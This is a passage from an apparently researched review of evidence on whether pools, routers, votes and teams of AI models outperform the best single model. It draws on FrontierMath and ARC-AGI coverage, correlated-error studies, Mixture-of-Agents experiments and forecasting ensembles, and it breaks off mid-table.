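Tomašev and colleagues, who published their patchwork hypothesis in December 2025, apply the same reasoning to whole networks of agents. They assume that one agent's strengths cover another's gaps. An agent that lacks a skill could delegate the step, or buy the skill in a market. The network could then get around the limits of any one design, such as its training data, tools or context length.

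In the view of Tomašev and colleagues, when general ability arrives depends on transaction costs, the costs of deploying agents and connecting them to one another, as well as on what the models can do. They leave open how far these costs will fall. If the costs stay high, few agents will work together and general ability will arrive later. If common standards bring them close to zero, the network of agents could grow very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with electricity and information technology, which first lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised and raised it only later.

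Patchwork AGI, in which general intelligence emerges from a network of AI agents, might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether networks routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that the best teams complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. Tomašev and colleagues count a network that includes people as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the people do only narrow jobs and the agents set the goals. Including people makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a person could fill almost any gap.

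Their criteria suggest that it would count against the hypothesis if the best teams did little that the best single model could not do on the same budget, or if teams of different models did no better than teams of copies. The hypothesis would also fail if single models closed their gaps before transaction costs fell far enough.

Some of the current evidence is unfavourable. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take the idea of a cognitive division of labour seriously in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that shares an author with the patchwork paper. But they acknowledge that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, with the same general model playing every role under different prompts, so the gains often come from working in parallel. They think it is unclear whether this will change.

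### The capability envelope

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) formally models how a team's skills combine. In its main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of a team's average scores in the two skills, which penalises weakness in either. Each specialist alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5.

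They define the capability envelope as the set of all average skill profiles that a group's members could form. Mathematically, this is the closed convex hull of the members' profiles, the smallest closed region that contains them and every mixture of them. The balanced team's profile lies halfway between the coder's and the writer's, at a point that no individual occupies.

The profiles also include a coordination skill, c, which determines how well a team works as it grows. For a team of m workers,

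output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the team grows. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks with team size because people have to keep track of more colleagues. The best team size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, which is 6 for specialists with a c of 0.75. Twelve specialists therefore produce more as two teams of six (165.3 units) than as one team of twelve (158.9).

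Two coordinators who score only 1 at both coding and writing, but have a c of 0.97, would rank last on any test of individuals. Yet adding them to the team raises total output to 182.0. A forecaster who tracks only the best individual scores would miss this kind of gain. If c rises above 1, output per worker keeps growing with team size, so a small improvement in coordination could have a large effect without changing any benchmark score. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that today's AI teams are still below that threshold, and stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

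The example is weaker support for combining AI systems than it first appears, because its specialists are people. The AI workers are all copies of one model, so they have identical profiles and their envelope is a single point. The definition also covers teams of specialised AI models, but the gain then depends on how much those models differ.

### How well the arithmetic holds up

The 81% figure depends on someone knowing where to divide the task and which system is better at each part. If a coordinator assigns steps at random, each step succeeds 55% of the time and the whole task 30% of the time, which is worse than two separate attempts. If it picks the better system for 90% of steps, the whole task succeeds 69% of the time. Many tasks also can't be divided cleanly. Imas and colleagues give the example of building and documenting a software product. Two people working side by side can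 keep the whole design in mind and fix mismatches immediately, but in a team of twenty, meaning gets lost as work passes from person to person.

Failures at different steps may also be correlated, because a hard task tends to be hard throughout. This matters little with two steps, where A alone finishes between 10% and 20% of tasks and the pair between 80% and 90%, however strong the correlation. It matters more with four. If the failures at every step fall on the same tasks as far as possible, A alone finishes 20% and the pair 90%, so the pair is 4.5 times as successful, compared with 20 times if failures are independent. The pair's lead in percentage points is slightly larger than with independent failures, but the ratio no longer grows as steps are added. Anchan and Sen saw signs of such clustering. Under their model, by one measure of success, a single copy has a 1% chance of completing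 a 50-transaction list without an error, but the copy completed 6% of these lists.

A weakness that both systems share lowers the pair's chance of success more than a weakness that only one has. If the four-step task gains a fifth step at which A and B each succeed 20% of the time, the pair's chance falls from 66% to 13%. The joint failure rate therefore still matters for pipelines, but forecasters would have to measure it for each step.

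The most serious obstacle to a lasting jump is that A's weak step may be the first to improve. On the two-step task, the ratio of the pair's success rate to A's is 0.9 divided by A's success rate at its weak step. If a new version of A raises that rate from 0.2 to 0.6, A alone finishes 54% of tasks, and the pair's advantage shrinks from 4.5 times to 1.5 times. If handoffs work 80% of the time, A alone matches the pair when its success rate at the weak step reaches 0.72. Developers also have good reason to work on the weak step. Raising A's success rate at its strong step from 0.9 to 1.0 increases its success rate on the whole task from 18% to 20%, while raising the weak step from 0.2 to 0.3 increases it to 27%.

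### The advocates' replies

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a single model cannot match specialists on every task. Training one model on many different tasks forces a compromise between them, so it does worse on each task than a specialist would. They add that larger models and more data bring diminishing returns. In their analysis, specialists also need far less data, because each has a simpler problem to learn.

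That comparison favours the specialists because it assumes that the division into tasks is known and that routing is nearly perfect, while the single model has to learn without knowing that any division exists. Liao and colleagues then add the expected loss from routing mistakes, which is the chance of choosing the wrong specialist times the resulting loss. They conclude that an intermediate number of agents is best. Their formula supports this only if adding agents also makes each agent's problem simpler, since both of its terms otherwise grow with the number of agents. They also accept that mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to specialised parts of one network, work on the same principle. A single model can therefore get some of the benefits of specialisation internally, though they reply that separate agents can also use outside tools and work through many steps.

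They argue that multi-agent systems have a poor record because most have been badly designed. They recommend putting critics or checks after long chains of steps, where errors have built up, and votes or verification before critical decisions. Tomašev and colleagues base their case more on cost, and expect specialists to remain somewhat cheaper even if leading models become much cheaper. This is a good reason to expect people to keep using combinations, but it does not show that combinations will do things no single model can.

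Advocates can also argue that handoffs need not lose much information. Anchan and Sen describe work by Meyerson and colleagues, who split the Towers of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, into a million single steps and completed it without an error. Each agent received the full position of the discs instead of a summary. Imas and colleagues add that copies of one model can share whole codebases, derivations and contexts. But copies have the same strengths and weaknesses, so the agents that can hand over work most easily have the least to gain from each other's skills.

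## Benchmark records: how many problems at least one system solves

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counts the FrontierMath problems that at least one AI model had solved. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, and nearly all of them are private. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is unlikely to get one right by luck.

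### The FrontierMath count of October 2025

FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. In October 2025 the best single run by any model solved 29% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI then pooled 127 runs in six groups and counted the problems that at least one run solved.

| Group | Runs | Solved at least once | Problems no other group solved |
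|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models from Epoch AI's regular tests | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Other experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |
| All groups | 127 | 57% | – |

Together the runs solved 165 problems, a union coverage of 57%. Of these, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups, and Epoch AI concluded that models do not have very different skill profiles, even when they come from different developers. The overlap between models is probably a little smaller than the overlap between groups, because o4-mini appears in more than one group.

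ChatGPT Agent accounts for 14 of the 25 problems that only one group solved. It was the only system in the pool that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure published results. The largest source of variety was therefore probably web search, a tool that developers can add to other models. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved just one problem that no other group solved.

Most of the difference between 29% and 57% came from repeated attempts. One run of ChatGPT Agent solved about 80 problems, and 16 runs solved 142. The other five groups, with 111 runs between them, added 23 more, or eight percentage points. Adding a second model appears to have helped little more than running the first one again. GPT-5's 32 runs would have added only 10 problems to ChatGPT Agent's total, and another 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent would have added about nine if its gains had kept shrinking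 at the same rate.

### The estimated cap of 70%

Epoch AI also estimated how many problems the same models could solve with unlimited attempts. Earlier evidence suggested that each doubling of the number of runs adds the same number of percentage points to the share solved, which would eventually take it to 100%. GPT-5's gains shrank instead. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems picked at random from those that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

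Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 could gain at most about one more point and ChatGPT Agent about six. Epoch AI assumed that these gains would come from different problems, which raises the total from 57% to 64%, and allowed six more points for all the other models. This gives a cap of 70%, which Epoch AI calls guesswork. Both assumptions raise the estimate.

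A problem may still be solvable even if 132 runs have all failed. If a solution takes ten steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, the model will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. It would need about 700 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving it at least once.

### Later scores and the corrected benchmark

The cap applied only to the models of October 2025. Epoch AI projected that a single model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, which seemed believable because 57% of the problems had already been solved by at least one model.

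The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. GPT-5.4 Pro then set a record of 50% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By September 2026 the best score was 94% (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A single model must therefore have passed 57%, and then 70%, between GPT-5.4 Pro's record and September. Counting from October 2025, the pool's lead time was between two months and a year.

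However, these scores come from different versions of the benchmark. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems as corrected and five as removed, which leaves 172 of the original 300 in those tiers (57%) unchanged. In October 2025 Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of problems.

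This 57% matches the union coverage only by coincidence, but so many errors must have made the October count too low. The October runs left 125 problems unsolved, and at least 118 of those were faulty if no model ever matched a faulty answer. The true number is probably lower, because some corrections may not have changed the answer. Still, much of the 43% joint failure rate may have come from errors in the answer key, which would also have made the 70% cap too low. The corrections probably also explain part of the rise from 50% to 94%.

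### Where the gains came from

Epoch AI had proposed interpreting a new record as a gain in reliability if it comes from problems that some model has already solved, and as a gain in abilities if it comes from problems that no model has solved before. *AI in math*, Epoch AI's list of its work on mathematics, includes no second count of the Tier 1 to 3 problems that at least one model has solved. But Epoch AI published the necessary figures for Tier 4, which then had 48 private problems, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.4 report.

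| Record run | Problems solved | Of those some model had already solved | Of those no model had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 (13%) | 5 of 8 | 1 of 40 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 (31%) | 11 of 13 | 4 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 (38%) | 17 of 18 | 1 of 30 |

Union coverage was a good guide to which problems the next model would solve. This is partly trivial, since easy problems tend to be solved first and stay solved. A stricter test uses only the problems that the previous record run had missed. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, the best run had solved nine problems and all models together had solved 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, so it must have solved at least two of the four that the best run had missed. It solved only four of the 35 that no model had solved. The pooled results therefore did give some extra information about which problems would be solved next, though these numbers are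 very small.

The source of the gains changed from one record to the next. GPT-5.2 Pro's run solved six more problems than the previous best. Four were problems no model had solved before, and the other two were a net gain on problems some model had already solved. By Epoch AI's criterion, most of this was new ability. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three more than GPT-5.2 Pro, a net two from problems some model had already solved and one that no model had. On that last problem, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

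Union coverage also roughly predicted the next record score. Before the three runs, it was 8, 13 and 18 problems, and the runs solved 6, 15 and 18 respectively. On Tier 4, all earlier models combined were about one record ahead of the best single model. Someone extrapolating from single-model scores would have been about one release late, or a few months in this period.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI could see and those it could not, and found no statistically significant difference in either tier. On Tier 4, the model solved 55% of the hidden problems and 25% of the others.

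By September 2026, combining systems could add almost nothing on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected version, equivalent to 40 of 41 private problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem later that month. This brought union coverage to 100%, one problem more than the best single run.

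### Pooled entries in the ARC-AGI contests

Two older contests had much more varied lead times. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The winning entry in the 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, but 49% of the puzzles were each solved by at least one entry, according to the ARC Prize organisation. No single entry passed 49% until the 2024 contest, about four years later, when the best reached 55.5%.

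The 2024 entries together reached 81%, but this time their lead lasted only weeks. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar hidden set, using far more computing power than the contest allowed. By September 2026 OpenAI had reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the original version of the test.

The pooled scores overstate what a working combination could have done in either year, because the pool got credit if any answer from hundreds of entries was correct, while each entry could submit only two or three answers per puzzle. The 2020 pool stayed ahead for years because single systems were improving slowly on these puzzles. The 2024 pool lost its lead much sooner, when a new kind of reasoning model arrived. A forecaster who expected the second lead to last as long as the first would have been badly wrong.

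### Joint failures in larger pools

In June 2026, Chen measured the joint failure rate, β, for pools of up to 67 models. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| | MATH-500 | Competitive programming | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
| Best single system | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
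| Union coverage | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Largest gain from selection | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |
| Questions that every model failed | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| β | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| 95% interval for β | 3.0–8.1% | 2.6–17.6% | 0–3% |

The joint failure rates depend on very few questions. In programming, all 18 models failed the same five problems, so the true rate could be as low as 2.6% or as high as 17.6%. The mathematics result is firmer because Chen found a similar rate on a harder set, where every model failed the same 13 of 298 problems (4.4%).

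Chen's data also confirm that one cannot infer β from ρ. The average ρ was almost the same for programming (0.27) and the science questions in GPQA-Diamond (0.25), but the share of problems that every model failed was 7.9% for programming and zero for GPQA-Diamond.

The possible gains of 10 to 15 percentage points depend on which model counts as the best, and leaving the strongest current model out of the pool will make combining systems look more valuable than it is. The GPQA-Diamond figures omit the newest reasoning models because Chen reached the spending limit before their results were complete. The best model in the remaining pool scored 84.6%. In OpenAI's table from September 2026, all six models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on this benchmark. The two sets of questions are not identical, but even a perfect router could gain at most four points over a model that scores 96%.

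### How the answer format changes the ceiling

Union coverage of 100% on a multiple-choice test may be a poor measure of what models know. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be less than one in a million. The guesses would raise union coverage, but a router couldn't tell which model had guessed correctly.

Chen tested this by giving models 79 GPQA-Diamond questions with the answer options removed. A panel of five language models graded the written answers. All the models failed the same 10 questions, so β rose from zero to 12.7%, with an interval from 6.2% to 22.0%. The science content was the same, so the change came from the format.

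But removing the options barely changed the largest possible gain from selection, which was about nine points with them and ten without. Although the format strongly affects β, in this case union coverage and the best model's accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 100% to about 87% and from 91% to 77%.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

If models' errors become more alike as they improve, the advantage of combining them should shrink. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the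 same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

They then tested which features of a pair were associated with higher agreement. Sharing a developer added about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one, and sharing a base architecture added about eight on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more often. In their statistical model of the smaller leaderboard, agreement is about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. On the larger leaderboard, the corresponding rise is only from about 40% to 45%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

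Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a score of one means complete agreement. The measure calculates observed agreement from the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that put 51% and 49% on the same option count as very similar even though their top answers differ. Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes became more similar by this measure as the models became more capable.

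Both studies are more informative about voting than about routing. A wrong answer is more likely to win a vote when several models give it, but a router's ceiling depends only on whether models fail on the same questions, whichever wrong answers they give. Errors in the answer key may also explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the true answer, and their agreement will count as a shared mistake. The FrontierMath corrections show how common such errors can be, although that benchmark is much harder to write than the tests in these studies.

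Chen's 2026 correlations all come from one date, so they can't show whether errors have continued to become more alike. They suggest that choosing models from different developers makes errors only slightly more varied. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the error correlation (ρ) was 0.40 for models from the same developer and 0.38 for models from different ones.

In September 2026, the best models still had different strengths, at least across fields. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics, with 170 on its mathematics index, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, according to OpenAI's own table. Someone who knows only the type of task can use such differences to choose a model.

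A single model may also be able to learn what other models in the pool can do. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model on the weaker one's answers, and it improved more on tasks where the two differed more. If this holds for leading models, variety in a pool could shorten the pool's lead over single models, because developers can use one model's answers to train the next.

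### A scaling law for pools of models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model improves with size. In *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed one for pools of models. They scored 71 open models on predicting text by their loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next. They then imagined a perfect selector that picks the model in the pool with the lowest loss on each text.

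They searched for the pools with the lowest loss at each total size and fitted this curve:

loss = A × P^(−α) + floor

P is the total number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) across the whole pool, in billions. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as P grows, A sets how much of the loss adding parameters can remove, and the floor is the loss that would remain if P grew without limit.

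| | A | α | Floor | Loss at 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | 1.11 | 0.358 | 2.21 | 2.42 |
| Pairs from the same family | 1.23 | 0.850 | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| Pairs from different families | 1.19 | 0.552 | 2.04 | 2.13 |
| Pools of 2 to 71 models | 2.02 | 0.350 | 1.25 | 1.65 |

The last column follows from the fitted curves. At the same total size, two models from different families do better than two from the same family, and larger pools do much better than either. The floor for pools is 43% lower than for single models. Lu and colleagues conclude that pools can reach a level of performance that no single model can at any size.

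The data don't fully support that conclusion. The single-model curve has three parameters fitted to only 12 models, so its floor is an uncertain extrapolation. The floor for same-family pairs also looks wrong, because it is slightly higher than the floor for single models. With a perfect selector, pairing the best single model with a tiny partner would never do worse than using that model alone. Lu and colleagues say that the numbers depend on the pool of models and are not universal constants.

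The perfect selector may or may not be realistic, depending on when it chooses. In the paper's formula it chooses once per text, and a program can come close to that by running every model and averaging the probabilities they give to the whole text. For m models, the average's total loss is at most ln(m) higher than that of the best model for that text. With 71 models, this limit is about 4.3, or 0.004 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens. This method takes a lot of compute because every model has to run, but it doesn't require knowing which model is best.

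The paper's introduction instead describes a selector that chooses between models at every token, after seeing what the token is. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the next word is "yes" and another gives a 90% chance that it is "no". Whichever of the two words comes next, the selector gets credit for a 90% prediction. No real system could match this, because it would have to give both words a 90% chance at once.

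Better text prediction also doesn't necessarily mean solving more problems. The 71 models weren't trained to follow instructions or to reason, and a pool can predict many kinds of text well even if none of its members can prove a hard theorem. The law compares pools and single models of the same total size and doesn't include dates, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a single model would need to catch up.

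## Controlled experiments: combinations of language models against the best one

Experiments can measure how much a working combination closes the gap between the best single system and union coverage. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the combination makes a dozen model calls per question, the best single model should get a dozen attempts too.

### Mixture-of-Agents and repeated sampling

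The best-known dispute over baselines began in June 2024 with a fusion method called Mixture-of-Agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged six open models in three layers. In the first layer, each model answers the question alone. In the second, each model reads all six answers and writes a new one. In the last, one model reads the six new answers and writes the final answer. The method needs no training, only an instruction telling the models to combine the answers and allow for mistakes in them.

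AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 instructions on which a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The score is how often the judge picks the new answer, adjusted for length. The team of language models scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, the strongest single model in the comparison, and 51.3% for WizardLM, the strongest member of the team. But the team made about 13 model calls per instruction, while GPT-4o made one.

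Wang and colleagues also ran a fairer test on a two-layer version, replacing the six different first-layer models with six samples from one model. The score fell from 61.3% to 56.7%, which they took as evidence that diversity helps. However, the result depends on which model supplies the samples. In a separate comparison of models in the first-layer role, Qwen1.5-110B also scored 56.7%, but WizardLM scored 63.8%, more than the mixed team. If both comparisons used the same set-up, as the matching figures suggest, the original paper already included a single-model team that beat the mixed one.

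In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a mixed team of the same six models with a version that took all six first-layer answers from WizardLM, the best member. They kept the benchmark and the final writer the same. The WizardLM version scored 65.7%, the mixed team 59.1% and a single WizardLM answer 53.1%. Mixing models therefore gained 6.0 points over the single answer, while sampling WizardLM repeatedly gained 12.6.

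AlpacaEval scores answers by GPT-4's preference rather than by correctness. Li and colleagues therefore switched to three tests with known answers and used three small models, each the best of the three on a different test. They tried 13 mixed teams, each producing six first-layer answers, and had the general-purpose model Qwen2-7B write the final answer.

| | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
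|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the test, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixed teams | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six samples of the best model for the test | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

No mixed team beat six samples from the right specialist on any test. On code and mathematics, none matched a single answer from the specialist. In mathematics, fusing the specialist's own samples also lowered the score slightly, probably because Qwen2-7B, which wrote the final answer, scores only 53.8% on that test. When the mathematics model also wrote the final answer, the score rose to 69.8%. Fusion can therefore lose good answers if the model writing the final one is weak at the task.

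A mixture of models did narrowly win when Li and colleagues pooled the three tests and treated the source of each question as unknown. The best mixture averaged 60.0%, against 59.7% for six samples of the best all-round model. Routing each question to the right specialist model would have averaged 61.7%, with one model call instead of seven. The router would only need to identify whether a question is about code, mathematics or general knowledge. When models differ mainly in which subjects they are good at, choosing a specialist seems to work better than combining answers from all of them.

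### Votes among unequal models

A simple majority vote gives every member equal influence, so weak members can outvote a strong one. Chen tested this by forming all 455 possible trios from 15 models and comparing each trio's vote with its best member. On average, voting lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on the hard test, MMLU-Pro, and by 2 points on the easier mix. Trios with less correlated errors seemed to do better on the hard test, but the data were also consistent with no relationship.

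A larger vote on legal questions had a similar result. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and checked by Colombian lawyers and law students. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, a realised share of about −0.8. This was well above the models' average of 74.6%, but four models scored higher than the vote.

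When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their errors added up instead of cancelling. That figure may be too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, but shared mistakes were clearly common. The models also ranked much the same across the ten areas of law, so sending tax questions to one model and criminal questions to another would probably gain little.

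Manrique and colleagues conclude that better reliability must come from better models or from giving models the legal sources, not from consensus. Their result supports a narrower claim, because they tested an equal vote in which the weakest model, at 57.7%, counted as much as the strongest. A weighted vote, or a vote among the top four, might have done better. Lucky guesses also inflate the 98.4%, as on other multiple-choice tests.

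### Routers that cannot tell which model is right

A router can ignore weak models, but it has to predict which model will succeed before it sees any answers. The router described earlier, which captured about 9% of the gap, was the simplest of four that Chen tested, and the other three did no better:

- A stronger statistical program estimated each model's chance of success from the wording of the question. Its realised share was −9%.
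- A program trained to name the best model directly had a realised share of −127%, so it lost more accuracy than perfect routing could have gained.
- GPT-5-mini read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths. It sent every question to the model with the best overall score, so it gained nothing.

Chen's explanation is that when strong models disagree, the wording of a question carries little information about which one will be right. This is consistent with the better results in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, where the queries covered several kinds of task, so the type of task helped predict which model would be right.

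The evidence against routers is still limited. Chen trained them only on the easier mix, where there was little to gain, and the 95% interval for the first router's realised share runs from −67% to 50%. These results don't establish that routers will also fail on hard tasks, where the gap is larger.

### Search with a score for each attempt

Routers, votes and fusions of this kind have no independent way to check an answer. *Wider or Deeper?*, by Misaki, Inoue and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI (2025), studies tasks where a program can score each attempt, for example by running code against tests. Their method builds a tree of attempts. At each step, the program asks the model either for a new answer or for a revision of an earlier one, using the feedback that answer received. To choose, it estimates from past scores how good the next attempt in each direction is likely to be,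 draws a random value from each estimate and follows the highest. Promising branches therefore get more attempts, but the search still tries uncertain ones.

With the same computing budget, this search beat repeated sampling and a standard tree search on programming and machine-learning tasks. One model wrote every attempt, so the gain came from better use of feedback and not from mixing models.

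Later in 2025, Sakana AI also let the search choose which model should write each attempt. The company reported that the mixture solved more puzzles than single models did on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC-AGI test. As in the relay in Hong and Page's model, one model can repair an attempt on which another got stuck. A relay needs a way to check attempts, and the example grids in each puzzle provide one, since a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong.

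But the check is incomplete, because a program can reproduce every example and still give the wrong grid for the test. Counting every puzzle with a correct answer anywhere in the tree therefore overstates performance, as the pooled scores from the ARC-AGI contests do.

### Pooled forecasts of world events

Averaging numerical answers needs no such check, so forecasting world events is well suited to pooling. An early example, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), combined forecasts from twelve language models and compared them with a human crowd's forecasts in a forecasting tournament. The two were about equally accurate, but this does not show that the pool was better than the best model given the same budget.

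In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic asked which models a forecaster should pool. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They tried every way of dividing five equal shares among five models, with at most three shares for any one model, and scored each combination on the site's scale, where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. The best combination gave two shares to a model they had trained for forecasting and one each to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

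They then removed each member in turn and found the best remaining team. Without Grok 4, the best team scored about 1.7 points worse, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone. The best team scored 0.6 points worse without the specially trained model, and less than 0.1 points worse without GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, so either could replace the other, while Grok 4's forecasts differed more from those of the other models.

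The test by Aitchison and colleagues does not quite establish their conclusion that drawing every sample from the strongest model is a mistake. The limit of three shares excluded any team made up of one model. Each model's forecast was also the average of three samples, so the winning team used 12 samples while a single model used three. They chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they regard the order of the contributions as more reliable than the sizes.

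In a much larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set a harder target, asking whether two weaker models can match a stronger one that is not in the pool. They took published forecasts from 70 model set-ups and sorted the set-ups into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group they set aside the most accurate forecaster and tested every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They measured accuracy by squared error and learned each pair's weights on half of the questions.

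| | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best forecaster | 8 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Pairs that matched or beat the best forecaster | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Pairs that matched or beat both of their own members | 65.7% | 95.7% |

The most striking figure, 11 groups out of 16, is the least useful to a forecaster because Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs from their test scores. With about 70 pairs per group, some will do well by luck. Someone who had to pick a pair in advance would have a chance of success closer to 28%. The last row better measures what pooling adds, because it involves no such choice. Even a plain average did at least as well as both of its members about two-thirds of the time.

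The learned weights determine how much each model counts and, because they need not sum to one, can also correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues report that correcting single forecasters does not generally explain the gains. But they divided the data at random, so closely related questions could appear in both halves, which would make the learned weights look better than they are.

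Pooling worked best on financial questions, where the best forecaster in each group had a squared error between 0.210 and 0.247, only slightly better than the 0.25 scored by always answering 50%. On political questions, the best forecasters' errors were between 0.075 and 0.111, so pooling had less room to improve on them. Adding a third model raised the number of successful groups from 11 to 12, and adding a fourth and fifth did not raise it further.

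*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) provides less favourable evidence. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro describes the three models as effectively a single oracle with noise. At that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models would reduce squared error by roughly 15% compared with using one.

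The correlation arises partly because the events are unpredictable. If a coin lands heads, everyone who forecast 50% is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, even if no one could have done better. Spiro's figure therefore overstates how much the models share avoidable mistakes.

### More agents or different agents

Many multi-agent systems use several copies of one model, and their results are often cited in arguments about combining different models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* provides the largest controlled comparison. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team, on six sets of multi-step tasks. The single agent received more steps to make up for the team's extra workers. The design pairs each model with each kind of team, so it measures the effect of adding and arranging agents, not of mixing models.

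The teams differed in how the agents communicated. In one, they worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In another, they debated as equals. In a third, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work. The last had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. Success rates are averages over the models, and the changes are relative to the single agent.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
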